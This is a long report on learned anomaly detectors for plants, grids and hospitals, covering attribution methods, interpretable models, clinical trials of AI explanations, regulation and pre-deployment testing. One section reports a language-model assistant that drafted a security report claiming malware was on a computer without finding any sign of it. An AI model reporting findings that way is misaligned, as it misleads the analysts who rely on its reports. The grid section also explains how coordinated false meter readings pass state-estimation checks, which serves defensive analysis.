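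Fung and colleagues then gave the attribution methods a window of data that began exactly when the attack did. A method called LEMNA, which fits a simple model to the detector's responses to slightly altered inputs, improved most. In a 51-signal plant, the average rank it gave the attacked signal for the CNN would rise from about 13th to sixth. LEMNA did equally well on attacks that the CNN had missed. During an attack nobody knows when it started, so Fung and colleagues suggest that engineers use attribution afterwards, on stored data, where they can try different starting times. Attribution may therefore help the person investigating an incident more than the operator who had to respond to it.

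Attribution methods also have trouble with on-off actuators, such as valves that are either open or closed. With the ideal starting time, LEMNA's average ranking of the manipulated component for the CNN would be about second for actuators with a continuous range, fourth for sensors and 15th for on-off actuators. This is probably because attribution methods treat every signal as continuous. A gradient, for example, measures the effect of a slight change in a valve's position, which an on-off valve cannot make. Raw error ranked both kinds of actuator poorly. Plants can't treat this as rare, since 19 of the 43 SWaT manipulations involved actuators.

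Gradual attacks were harder still. In a small comparison of five simulated manipulations, the CNN took about 200 seconds to detect a reading that jumped to a false value, and more than 20 minutes to detect one that drifted there. When the reading jumped, LEMNA placed it an average of 12% of the way down its list. When it drifted, the average was 55%, slightly worse than a random order.

Since each method has different weaknesses, Fung and colleagues combined three of them. For a sensor, they add its scores from raw error, the saliency map and LEMNA, after putting all three on a common scale. For an actuator, they give the last two scores extra weight:

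$$a_{\text{combined}} = a_{\text{error}} + \beta\,(a_{\text{saliency}} + a_{\text{LEMNA}})$$

The combination beat each method alone. It worked best with $\beta$ at 2.5 and a wait of 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. Fung and colleagues chose these settings using the same attacks they report results on, so the combination might do worse at another plant.

### How accurate does a list have to be?

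Of the seven practitioners whom Fung and colleagues surveyed, three described false alarms that sent people on "wild goose chases", and two said that alarms came with too little data or context to trace the cause. The researchers then showed them a sample list from a SWaT attack and asked how useful it would be at different lengths and error rates, where the error rate is the share of attacks in which the list omits the manipulated signal. Each cell below gives the average rating, from 1 ("not at all useful") to 5 ("extremely useful"), with the error rate in brackets.

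| Signals listed, out of 34 | High error | Medium error | Low error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |
| All 34 | | | 2.43 (0%) |

The high error rates roughly match raw error on SWaT, and the medium ones match the combined method. Fung and colleagues conclude that practitioners would find the combined method moderately useful and would prefer to see 10 to 20 signals.

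Respondents seem to have preferred long lists mostly for their lower error rates. At a 20% error rate, lists of two and ten signals got the same rating. At 10%, the list of five scored one point higher than the list of 20. The wording of the survey may have contributed to this gap, because 10% was the lowest of the three error rates offered for five signals but the middle one for 20. With seven respondents, small differences mean little.

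Nobody in the survey diagnosed an attack, so the ratings show what people expect to find helpful, which can be a poor guide. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), writing about clinical decisions, cite an experiment in which Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between how useful people said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced them. A better test would give operators real and false alarms, with and without a ranking, and measure how long they take and how often they find the cause.

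### Models whose alarms contain the reason

Engineers can also choose a detector that needs no separate explanation. For example, a rule might require the flow meter to read above zero whenever the pump is running. When the readings violate this rule, the alarm can show which pump and meter are involved. Fung and colleagues note that writing such rules takes process knowledge and effort, so researchers have developed ways to extract them from data automatically.

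A physical balance is a rule based on a law of nature. Water can't leave a tank without the level falling, so for a tank with floor area $A$:

$$A\,\frac{\Delta h}{\Delta t} = q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}}$$

Here $\Delta h$ is the change in level over the time $\Delta t$, and the two $q$ terms are the flows in and out. If the tank has a floor area of 2 m² and no inflow, and the pump removes 2.4 m³ an hour, the level should fall by 400 mm in 20 minutes. If an attacker holds the reading at 700 mm, the screen can show the expected fall of 400 mm next to an observed fall of zero. The operator then knows that the level sensor or a flow meter is wrong, or that water is entering by a route nobody measures.

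Balances work best where the physics is well understood, as in power grids. They require much more engineering knowledge than fitting a neural network to recordings.

Clinical point scores work in a similar way on wards. If a score adds three points for fast breathing and two for a fast heart rate, the nurse can see which measurements to repeat. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that doctors have developed hundreds of scoring systems and that computers can now learn similar ones from data. The training software looks for the model that minimises

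$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{size of the model}$$

where size might be the number of rules or terms. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce errors by at least one percentage point to earn its place. This approach needs labelled examples of what the model should detect, so it suits hospitals better than plants.

Rudin argues that developers should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. In her account, an explanation is usually a second model that imitates the black box. If the imitation were perfect, it could replace the black box. Because it isn't, it is sometimes wrong, and the user can't tell when. Explanations can also leave out too much. Rudin shows heat maps of the parts of a dog photo that an image classifier used. The map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse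 flute".

She also argues that people often have information the model lacks, for example that a technician recalibrated a flow meter this morning. An operator can see how the recalibration affects a water balance, but not how much to discount a single anomaly score because of it.

Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate when the data has meaningful, well-organised inputs, though many developers assume they are. Her example is her work on predicting electrical failures in New York City, where the records were messy and some went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, different algorithms varied in performance by at most 1%. The team gained more by interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where they came from. Sparse models with meaningful inputs ended up the most accurate. The previous section's mixed results for simple detectors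 suggest that plants can't count on simple models being this accurate for every kind of attack.

*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) gives one practical reply to Rudin, which is that an owner cannot retrofit a readable model to an existing system but can add an explanation to it. The paper also describes experiments in two areas of public policy in which readable models were not necessarily easier to explain than black boxes. The researchers who ran those experiments still recommended readable models for mission-critical uses.

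Another reply is that "readable" can mean different things. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) quotes Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that calling a method inherently interpretable is "merely a claim that needs to be verified". For example, engineers can follow every step from inputs to score in the weighted-sum detector that Fung and colleagues tested, but its largest error pointed to the manipulated signal only 8% of the time. Rudin herself distinguishes between explaining how a model works and explaining how the world works. An operator looking for a broken pump mostly needs the second.

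Some researchers are trying to make black boxes easier to explain. According to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), image classifiers trained to resist small changes in their input often have gradients that people can interpret, while ordinary classifiers often have noisy ones. Plant detectors might benefit from the same training, but attribution methods that work on images have not always worked on plant data. Fung and colleagues tried three refinements of the saliency map that had improved explanations of images, and none beat the plain version.

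### A readable check that an attacker can satisfy

Power grids rely on a physical check called state estimation, and an attacker can defeat it even though engineers understand every equation. In its simplified linear form, the meter readings $z$ depend on the grid's unknown state $x$:

$$z = Hx + e$$

The matrix $H$ describes how the grid is connected, and $e$ is measurement noise. The software finds the state $\hat{x}$ that best fits the readings $z$, then calculates the residual $r = z - H\hat{x}$, the part of the readings that the fitted state doesn't explain. A large residual suggests a bad meter.

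Suppose one feeder supplies two branches, and all three lines have power meters. The state consists of the two branch flows, and the feeder reading should equal their sum. The table gives the readings in megawatts.

| Situation | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Feeder | Largest residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Attacker changes branch 1 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 3.3 |
| Attacker changes branch 1 and the feeder | 40 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
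| Attacker changes both branches | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0 |

Changing one meter's reading leaves a residual, but the best fit spreads the 10 MW discrepancy equally over all three meters, so ranking them by raw error would not identify the false one. If two readings are changed so that all three still fit a possible state of the grid, there is no residual.

The same thing happens in larger grids. If an attacker adds $Hc$ to the readings, for any change of state $c$, the best-fitting state moves from $\hat{x}$ to $\hat{x}+c$, and the residual stays the same:

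$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x}+c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

Fung and colleagues cite Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) for attacks of this kind. The attacker must know enough about $H$ and control the right meters, which may be difficult in practice. Singer and colleagues criticised grid studies that assume an attacker controls every sensor in a region, but the attacks in this example need only two of the three meters.

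The owner has to secure some of the readings. A better explanation of the residual wouldn't help, because the residual is correct for the readings it uses. Protecting any two of the three meters works, because two readings determine what the third should be. Protecting only the feeder meter isn't enough, since the attacker can raise one branch reading and lower the other by the same amount. The replayed readings in Blakely's tests showed that learned detectors have a similar weakness, because they have nothing to flag when the data look entirely normal.

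### Do explanations help clinicians reject bad advice?

In medicine, the debate is about whether an explanation should make a doctor trust a model's advice about a particular patient. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods are unlikely to provide the trust and transparency people expect from them in such decisions. Evidence from medical imaging gives their argument some support. A 2022 study compared seven heat-map methods with human experts on ten conditions that doctors commonly diagnose from chest X-rays, and the heat maps did worse, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*.

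Ghassemi does see a use for explanations in auditing and monitoring models to catch their flaws and biases, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. She says even an explanation added afterwards would have revealed the problem. An auditor can look at hundreds of explanations, so a pattern will show up even if some are wrong, but a doctor with one patient sees a single explanation and can't tell whether it's wrong.

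Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) revisit such criticisms and defend explainable AI in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. Both sides could accept that explanations help developers improve a model. It is harder to say whether explanations protect a busy clinician from the model's errors.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a survey of hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read nine written cases about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Some predictions came from a model the researchers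 had deliberately biased.

Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their unaided baseline when they saw the standard model's predictions and explanations. This figure combines the effects of both. The biased model reduced accuracy by 11.3 points. Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not mitigate this harm, and clinicians still relied too much on the automated advice.

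The experiment used diagnostic vignettes, so its results may not carry over to alarms on a ward. Unlike the participants, a nurse who answers an alarm can examine the patient, repeat a measurement or call a colleague. But a nurse with several patients may have less time to question a prediction than someone filling in a survey.

Explanations might even make over-reliance worse. *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. It also warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation for a cause. If an attribution ranks a newly prescribed drug first, a doctor may think the drug is harming the patient, when the model has only learned that very ill patients tend to receive it. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Babic and colleagues call the false sense of understanding a model "ersatz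 understanding".

### Evidence that would look different if the alarm were false

An explanation can persuade people without giving them any reason to believe the alarm. The detector produces a ranking whether the alarm is true or false, so the operator can't tell which it is from the existence of a ranking. The operator needs evidence that would probably look different if the alarm were false.

The earlier example of a plant with one false alarm a week and one attack a year shows how much such evidence can help. Only one alarm in 53 is real. Suppose the ranking puts a level sensor first, and the tank has a second level sensor that the detector doesn't use. Suppose also that the two sensors disagree in 95% of real attacks and in 1% of false alarms. Among 53 alarms, they would disagree in an average of 0.95 real alarms and 0.52 false ones. If the sensors disagree, the probability of an attack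 rises from about 2% to about 65%. If they agree, it falls to about one in 1,000.

The ranking still helped, because it showed the operator which gauge to check. It's best to treat attribution as a suggestion about where to look and to judge it by how much time it saves.

The second source has to be independent of the first. Two gauges connected to the same controller could both show false values if an attacker takes it over. A gauge read at the tank is safer, although it takes longer to check. On a ward, a nurse can take the patient's pulse by hand, without relying on the monitor, its network or the detector. This takes a minute and will expose a false heart rate, however convincing the explanation on the screen. It is less useful when the model predicts a deterioration that has not begun, since the patient may still look well.

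### Reports written by language models

Language models can now turn an alert into a written report, which is easier to read than a ranking but can contain invented facts. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months in the security team of a large university and built an assistant to draft such reports. The alerts concerned network traffic, so the study is only indirect evidence about plants and wards. When an alert arrived, the assistant looked up the outside address, found which device on the network had contacted it and identified the device's owner. An analyst then reviewed the draft and signed the final report.

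The first version of the assistant described its findings in text. Analysts didn't want to rely on text that the model might have made up, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. They used the assistant on only three alerts in more than four weeks. The researchers then made the software attach a screenshot of each page it had consulted. The language model could produce only text, so analysts knew it had not invented the screenshots. They used the assistant on 105 alerts over the next two months and kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of the reports.

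The researchers saw a clear change in attitude after adding the screenshots, but this was not a controlled experiment. The assistant changed in other ways during the trial, and three alerts are too few for a statistical comparison. Only six analysts took part, all experienced, and they chose which alerts to give the assistant.

Analysts used the assistant's evidence more often than they accepted its judgement. They used at least part of the draft's text in 91% of cases, but accepted its verdict in 67% and its recommended action in 69%. Of the 40 alerts that the assistant labelled uncertain, analysts closed 26 as harmless. Fifteen of these involved the same traffic pattern, from a service that the university's students often use. The analysts knew how common this traffic was, but the assistant could not look this up.

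Such figures don't show whether the reports were right. The analysts had read the draft before deciding, so they may have agreed partly because they relied on it too much, and nobody independently investigated the same alerts. Banstola and colleagues estimate that the heaviest users saved 30% to 50% of their time, but they based the comparison on how long analysts said the work took by hand.

A screenshot also proves only what was on the page. In one case, an alert's reference notes linked to known malware as background. The assistant looked up the malware in a public database and wrote its report as though the malware were on the university's computer, although it had found no sign of that. The analyst closed the alert as harmless. A genuine screenshot of the database entry would have shown nothing about that computer.

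## What do regulators and standards require of a learned alarm?

Regulators ask for documents, tests and human oversight far more often than they ask for a particular share of true alarms. A company's obligations depend on the kind of text that applies to it. Grid companies must follow "reliability standards", which are binding rules despite their name. Manufacturers need the FDA's permission to sell most medical detectors in the United States. Ordinary technical standards bind a company only if a contract or regulator refers to them, and guidance is voluntary.

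### A grid rule about anomalies

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) makes them mandatory in the United States by approving them. NERC's *CIP-015-1* covers monitoring inside a grid company's control networks, while older standards concentrated on the perimeter. According to FERC's approval order, *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025), the problem with focusing on the perimeter was that companies trusted suppliers and staff who had authorised access, and an attacker who got in the same way could move from device to device unseen.

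The standard requires owners of the more important control systems to choose which network data to collect, record their reasons, and have methods for detecting anomalous activity in those data and evaluating what they detect. Owners must also keep the data on each anomaly until they have finished dealing with it, and protect the data from intruders who want to delete their traces.

Auditors check these tasks mostly through documents, such as the detector's settings, the baseline of normal traffic and the records of what staff did about each anomaly. A company without any detection method violates the standard, but the standard's severity levels don't depend on how many attacks a detector misses or how many of its alarms are false.

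FERC's original instruction to NERC, in January 2023, was slightly more ambitious than the standard. It called for identifying anomalous activity "with a high level of confidence" and let companies choose how, as long as they logged their traffic, kept logs good enough to investigate an incident and protected those logs. The standard kept the duties to retain and protect data, but it does not require a high level of confidence or define one numerically.

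NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2024), a non-binding companion document, does not prescribe any technology and accepts anomaly detection with or without machine learning. It classes network traffic as anomalous if the traffic is unexpected, undesired, unusual or undetermined, so an anomaly need not be an attack. According to the document, many false alarms should be expected until staff have tuned the system, and suppressing alerts is not a violation while, for example, a turbine is out of service for maintenance.

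These requirements give owners an incentive to make their detectors less sensitive. Suppose a network detector raises 14 false alarms a day, like the plant detector with a 1% false-alarm rate. The owner then has more than 5,000 anomalies a year to evaluate. Raising the threshold reduces that work immediately and breaks no rule, although the detector will miss more attacks. A company that cares about security has its own reasons not to raise it too far, but an auditor applying the standard would have little ground to object.

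NERC would probably have struggled to set a minimum detection rate, because most companies see too few attacks to calculate one, and a rate measured on staged attacks would depend on who staged them. A limit on unexamined alarms would be easier to check, since an auditor could count the alarms nobody had looked at after a week.

The rule also does not cover the kind of detector that monitors water levels in SWaT. It concerns network traffic, and the drafters say that owners need not collect data from serial links or from 4–20 mA circuits, which many sensors use to send a reading as an electric current. If someone tampers with a sensor on such a circuit, the network may carry the false reading in ordinary messages. A grid company could comply in full without checking whether its readings are physically plausible.

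FERC's approval took effect on 2 September 2025, but owners have much longer to comply, and FERC has since widened the rule. The drafters had included systems outside the perimeter that control access to it, such as authentication servers, but dropped them after companies objected. FERC told NERC to put them back. NERC's board adopted the wider version, CIP-015-2, on 17 June 2026, according to the *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026) by IESO, Ontario's electricity system operator. FERC approved it on 10 August, according to Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026) and the American Public Power Association. Ontario's review period runs until 31 October. The US dates are now as follows.

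| From | What owners must monitor |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2028 | Networks of high- and medium-impact systems at control centres and their backups |
| 1 October 2029 | Also the systems that control electronic and physical access to those centres, as CIP-015-2 replaces CIP-015-1 |
| 1 October 2030 | Also the remaining medium-impact systems with outside connections, for example at substations, and associated equipment such as engineering workstations |
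| 1 October 2031 | Also the access-control systems for those remaining sites |

Dragos found adequate network monitoring in only 46% of the industrial environments it assessed. It sells such monitoring, and its customers may not be typical, but the figure suggests that many companies have little monitoring to build on. NERC has published a white paper on AI in real-time grid operations, but the paper creates no new requirements.

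### Advice for plants that want a learned detector

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* gives the most detailed official advice on learned models in plants. CISA and ASD's ACSC published it on 3 December 2025 with seven partners from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers much more of what operators care about than the grid rule does, but it is voluntary.

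CISA and ASD's ACSC want owners to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. If not, they recommend testing the new system in stages, beginning on equipment built for testing, where low realism is acceptable because it makes tests quick. Owners can then move to realistic systems that are not running the plant, including some with real control hardware attached. The new system should go into the live plant only after enough of this testing, and should be tested further there.

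The agencies also ask owners to know how many false positives and false negatives to expect, and how the false positives compare with the base rate of true positives. This comparison exposes a detector that raises 5,256 false alarms for each real attack. They do not say what ratio is acceptable.

Their worked example has the same gap. A fictional company wants a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, uses no more than 80% of the network's bandwidth, reduces downtime by 25% and cuts maintenance costs by 15%. Erroneous alarms must be "rare", give context and remain actionable, but the example doesn't quantify "rare". The cost target limits false alarms indirectly, because replacing healthy parts is expensive, but it would hardly reflect the alarms that operators investigate and dismiss. A one-line alarm budget, such as three false alarms a week, would fill the gap.

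The agencies distinguish passive models, whose recommendations engineers can put through their usual change procedure, from models that act directly on the process. Problems with models that act directly can escalate before an operator notices, so the agencies recommend points at which a person has to step in. They also want owners to set performance thresholds below which the plant goes back to a system without AI. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

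The advice on records is that owners should log the model's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity separate from any person's or ordinary machine's. These records can help establish who is accountable for a decision. After an unneeded shutdown, for example, the log can show what was on the operator's screen and when.

The agencies are least certain about explanations. They suggest that operators request clear documentation of how a model reached its output, and that owners explore interpretable models where possible. But they also call it "an open question" whether explanation tools would be adequate for industrial control systems. This level of doubt seems right, given how often the attribution methods tested by Fung and colleagues ranked the wrong signal first. An owner can reasonably prefer an interpretable model where it detects enough anomalies, and still refuse to accept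 an explanation in place of test results.

The agencies also acknowledge a shortage of standards. They describe current international AI standards as broadly aimed at office computing, and the three technical documents they list cover securing AI systems against attack. None of the three gives owners a recognised test for a detector's false alarms.

### When an alarm is part of the safety system

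Plants have had strict standards for safety equipment for decades, and learned models fit them badly. IEC 61508, the basic international standard for electronic safety systems, assigns each safety function one of four integrity levels. At the lowest level, a function that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown, must work more than 90% of the times it is needed. At the next level, it must work more than 99% of those times. A detector with 90% sensitivity therefore falls just short of the lowest level. The 2010 edition also lists AI fault correction as "not recommended" at the second level and above.

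ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, tries to bring AI into this framework. As a technical report, it sets no requirements. It sorts uses of AI by how much they can affect a safety function, from AI that makes the safety decision to AI that engineers have isolated so that it cannot influence the decision. Separately, it sorts the technology into three classes. For the first, existing safety standards are enough. For the second, developers can identify the additional methods needed. For the third, nobody can yet identify a sufficient set of methods. The successor project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification meant to turn the report into requirements, with guidance and examples in further parts.

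The requirements therefore depend largely on what the owner relies on the alarm to do. If a separate system will shut the plant down at a fixed pressure anyway, a learned detector that warns the operator earlier can be wrong without removing that protection. But if the owner's safety analysis counts the operator's response to the learned alarm as one of the plant's protections, the owner has to show that the detector raises the alarm reliably and that the operator has time to act.

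Under ISA-18.2, the ordinary alarm standard, engineers are supposed to write down an alarm's likely cause, what happens if nobody responds, and what the operator should do before they add it. This is easy for a high tank level, but a learned detector's single score can cross its threshold for hundreds of reasons. The only accurate instruction for the operator may be "find out what is wrong". Splitting the score by tank or by pump would at least let engineers write a different first step for each.

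### Is the software a medical device?

Unlike a plant's detector, one used in an American hospital may legally count as a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded software for clinicians from device regulation if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that acquires signals. It must work with medical information about a patient or similar material, and it must support a health professional's decisions. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

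Most monitors fail the first condition because the FDA treats repeated measurements, such as a heart trace or a run of readings from a continuous glucose sensor, as a pattern. A model that reads a patient's heartbeat from an adhesive patch and warns of deterioration is therefore normally a device, even if clinicians can fully follow its reasoning. A model that uses only occasional measurements from the patient's chart might escape regulation, but only if clinicians can follow its reasoning. This is the closest US law comes to requiring clinical alarms to be explainable. It works as an incentive, since a developer with a readable model may be able to avoid FDA review, while one with a black box has to submit evidence.

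The 2022 version of the FDA's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, listed, as an example of a device, software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a clinician. The agency's January 2026 revision is more lenient towards some software that offers a single recommendation, but the condition about signals still applies because Congress wrote it into law.

Hundreds of hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model without FDA authorisation. In April 2024 the FDA authorised another sepsis product, the Sepsis ImmunoScore from Prenosis, through its De Novo route. That route is for low- to moderate-risk devices with no predecessor on the market, and it also sets conditions that later devices of the same kind must meet.

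The ImmunoScore estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from 22 measurements, including vital signs and blood tests. Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, tested it on patients from hospitals that had not contributed to its development. It ranked a patient with sepsis above one without 81% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with the 63% that Wong and colleagues measured for Epic's model, because the ImmunoScore patients already had a suspected infection, whereas Epic's model scored everyone in the hospital. The study measured how well the score predicts sepsis but did not test whether patients fared better when doctors saw it, so FDA authorisation does not mean that the tool has been shown to save lives.

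In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance for AI-enabled devices in general. The agency asks manufacturers to describe the model and its training data, report performance for different groups of patients, show that users can understand the information on the screen, and plan how to monitor the device after sale. Like all FDA guidance, these are recommendations for satisfying the law, but the agency will probably question a manufacturer that ignores them.

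### Changing the model after authorisation

A plant owner can retrain a detector every night without anyone's approval, and CISA and ASD's ACSC advise continuous updating with new data. By contrast, a medical manufacturer usually has to make a new submission to the FDA for a significant change to a device. Waiting months for each update would leave hospitals with an outdated model, so in 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to approve changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

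The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. In a plan, the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes, and only those, without another submission.

As an invented example, the maker of a ward detector might plan to retrain it once a year on data from new hospitals. Its protocol could require the new version to catch at least 80% of deteriorations and raise no more than two false alarms a day on a 20-bed ward, in tests on records the developers had not used. A version that caught 85% but raised three false alarms a day would fail, and the old one would stay in use. Extending the detector to children would fall outside the plan.

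Such a plan addresses an industry complaint, reported by Tan and Hoffmann, that AI products behave differently over their lifetime. The product still changes, but users can know in advance how far it may change and what tests it must pass first. A plant owner could also write the same three parts into a contract with a vendor.

### Alarms and security in medical equipment

The international standard for medical alarms, IEC 60601-1-8, dates from 2006 and was amended in 2012 and 2020. It requires manufacturers to give each alarm a high, medium or low priority based on how severe the harm could be and how soon it could happen. A stopped heart gets a high priority, while a warning that a patient may develop a fatal infection over the next day would probably get a medium one. The priority doesn't depend on how likely the alarm is to be true, so an alarm that is right nine times in ten can sound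 the same as one that is right once in ten.

If a device uses something more elaborate than a fixed limit, such as a neural network, to decide that an alarm condition exists, the standard requires the instructions for use to outline how it does so. A nurse can learn from this outline how the device works in general, but not why a particular alarm went off. The standard also sets no limit on false alarms, so a device can comply even if its alarms are nearly always false.

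Device security has separate rules. A law enacted in December 2022 requires the maker of a new device that can connect to the internet to give the FDA a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities, a way of supplying updates and a list of the device's software components. The June 2025 version of the FDA's cybersecurity guidance also recommends that devices detect and log security events. Both the law and the guidance apply to manufacturers. The FDA would not ordinarily review a learned detector that a hospital buys to monitor the traffic of all its devices, because that is a network product.

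### Grid and hospital detectors under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers both plants and hospitals, and most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems. An infrastructure system is high-risk if its developer intends it as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Medical software is high-risk if it counts as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most software that monitors patients. Emergency triage systems are also high-risk.

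The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, say that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components of infrastructure, but that systems that monitor water pressure, for example, may. The high-risk rules would then not cover a model that looks only for intruders in network traffic, but could cover one that looks for leaks. A prediction-error detector responds to both leaks and attacks, so its legal status may depend on how the developer describes its purpose. A vendor who wants to avoid the high-risk duties has a reason to sell it as a security product, and the operator may then use it to look for leaks anyway.

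Three articles matter most for the person answering an alarm. Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, its known limits and, where applicable, what information it can provide to explain an output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override it, and stop it. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and security throughout the system's life, including resistance to manipulated inputs.

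The word "appropriate" specifies almost nothing. A developer could correctly declare 99% accuracy for a detector whose alarms are almost all false. Technical standards may eventually define the word more precisely. Until then, a buyer can ask for the detector's precision at the rate of events in their own plant or ward.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. It gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that affect them, but not of decisions based on the infrastructure systems. An operator who wants to know why the alarm went off has to rely on Articles 13 and 14, which are about making output usable and do not require a reason for each alarm.

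None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law that postponed them entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as infrastructure, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission had also proposed, in December 2025, to regulate AI in medical devices mainly through device law, so a manufacturer planning for 2028 should follow both the AI rules and device law.

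### The requirements side by side

| Text | Force | Explanation | Evidence of performance | Human oversight | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-015-1 and CIP-015-2 | Binding in stages from October 2028 | None | None | A method for evaluating anomalies | Yes |
| Guidance by CISA and ASD's ACSC | Voluntary | Encouraged, with doubts | Staged tests, and false alarms against the base rate | Yes | Yes |
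| IEC 61508 | Technical standard | None for each alarm | Limits on failure for each safety level | Depends on the function | Yes, on design and testing |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Report without requirements | Advice | Advice | Advice | Advice |
| FDA device authorisation | Binding before sale | Clear information for users | Yes, for the intended use | Depends on the device | Yes |
| FDA change plan | Optional, binding once authorised | Users learn of updates | Tests that each change must pass | Depends on the device | Yes |
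| IEC 60601-1-8 | Technical standard | Outline of the alarm logic | No minimum precision | Assumes that someone responds | Partly |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Enough to interpret the output | "Appropriate" accuracy, declared | Yes | Yes |

Manufacturers have to prove more before selling a medical detector than an industrial one, although plant operators have fewer ways than clinicians to check an alarm themselves. The reason is more historical than logical, since regulators have long reviewed medical products one by one but have mostly left plant owners to choose their own equipment and be responsible for the results.

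The largest legal gap concerns industrial plants. An American plant owner who installs a learned detector for false sensor readings has good guidance available, but the texts in the table impose no binding duty to show that the detector works. Detectors that combine patient measurements with network traffic raise a different problem, because a medical regulator would look at the patient measurements and a security auditor at the network traffic.

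Even where the law requires evidence, most of it concerns the product in general rather than its performance at a particular site. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's results from the hospitals in its studies, and a European developer declares one accuracy for all its customers. A ward can't predict from either how many alarms its nurses will get on a given night. The hospital or plant has to measure that itself, preferably before the alarms reach anyone.

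## How can a detector be tested before its alarms reach anyone?

A plant owner or hospital can learn a lot about a detector before any operator or nurse has to respond to its alarms. The team writes down what the detector must do, replays old data through it, tests it on artificial faults and attacks, and then runs it on live data without showing anyone its alarms. A small group of staff starts responding to the alarms only after these steps. Later steps tend to cost more, so finding a bad detector early saves money.

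### What the detector has to do

A usable requirement for a detector specifies the event to detect, how early the alarm must sound, how many false alarms the staff can handle, and what they should do when an alarm sounds. Duke Health, the hospital system that introduced Sepsis Watch, settles much of this before building a model. According to *Accelerating health system innovation*, Duke's developers agree on outcome measures with clinical experts and set targets relative to standard practice. They judge models by the number of alerts per shift and the time it takes to evaluate each one, as well as by sensitivity and precision.

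How early an alarm must sound depends on how long the response takes. In the earlier example of a tank with a falsified level reading, the pump lowers the water by 20 mm a minute, so a tank holding 700 mm of water is empty after 35 minutes. If an operator needs 15 minutes to read the gauge at the tank and stop the pump, the alarm has to sound within 20 minutes. If it sounds after 25 minutes, the test should count the event as missed.

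A detector's test results can depend heavily on which events are counted. In *Heuristic burst detection method using flow and pressure measurements*, Bakker, Vreeburg and colleagues (2014) used five years of Dutch data to test a detector that finds burst water pipes by comparing measured flow and pressure with forecasts. In the three supply areas, it caught 50%, 26% and 8% of all reported bursts. The lowest figure came from the largest area, probably because a small burst is hard to see in a large flow. When they counted only the 38 larger bursts out of 274, the detector caught around 80% in every area. A water company may reasonably care only about large bursts, but it should say so before the test, because otherwise the developer can define the event afterwards to match what the detector caught.

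### Replaying data from after the training period

The easiest test is to run the detector on recordings that were not used to train it. These should come from after the training period, because a live detector always works on later data. Blakely's test periods fell within the training period, so his results do not show how well the detectors would have done the following year.

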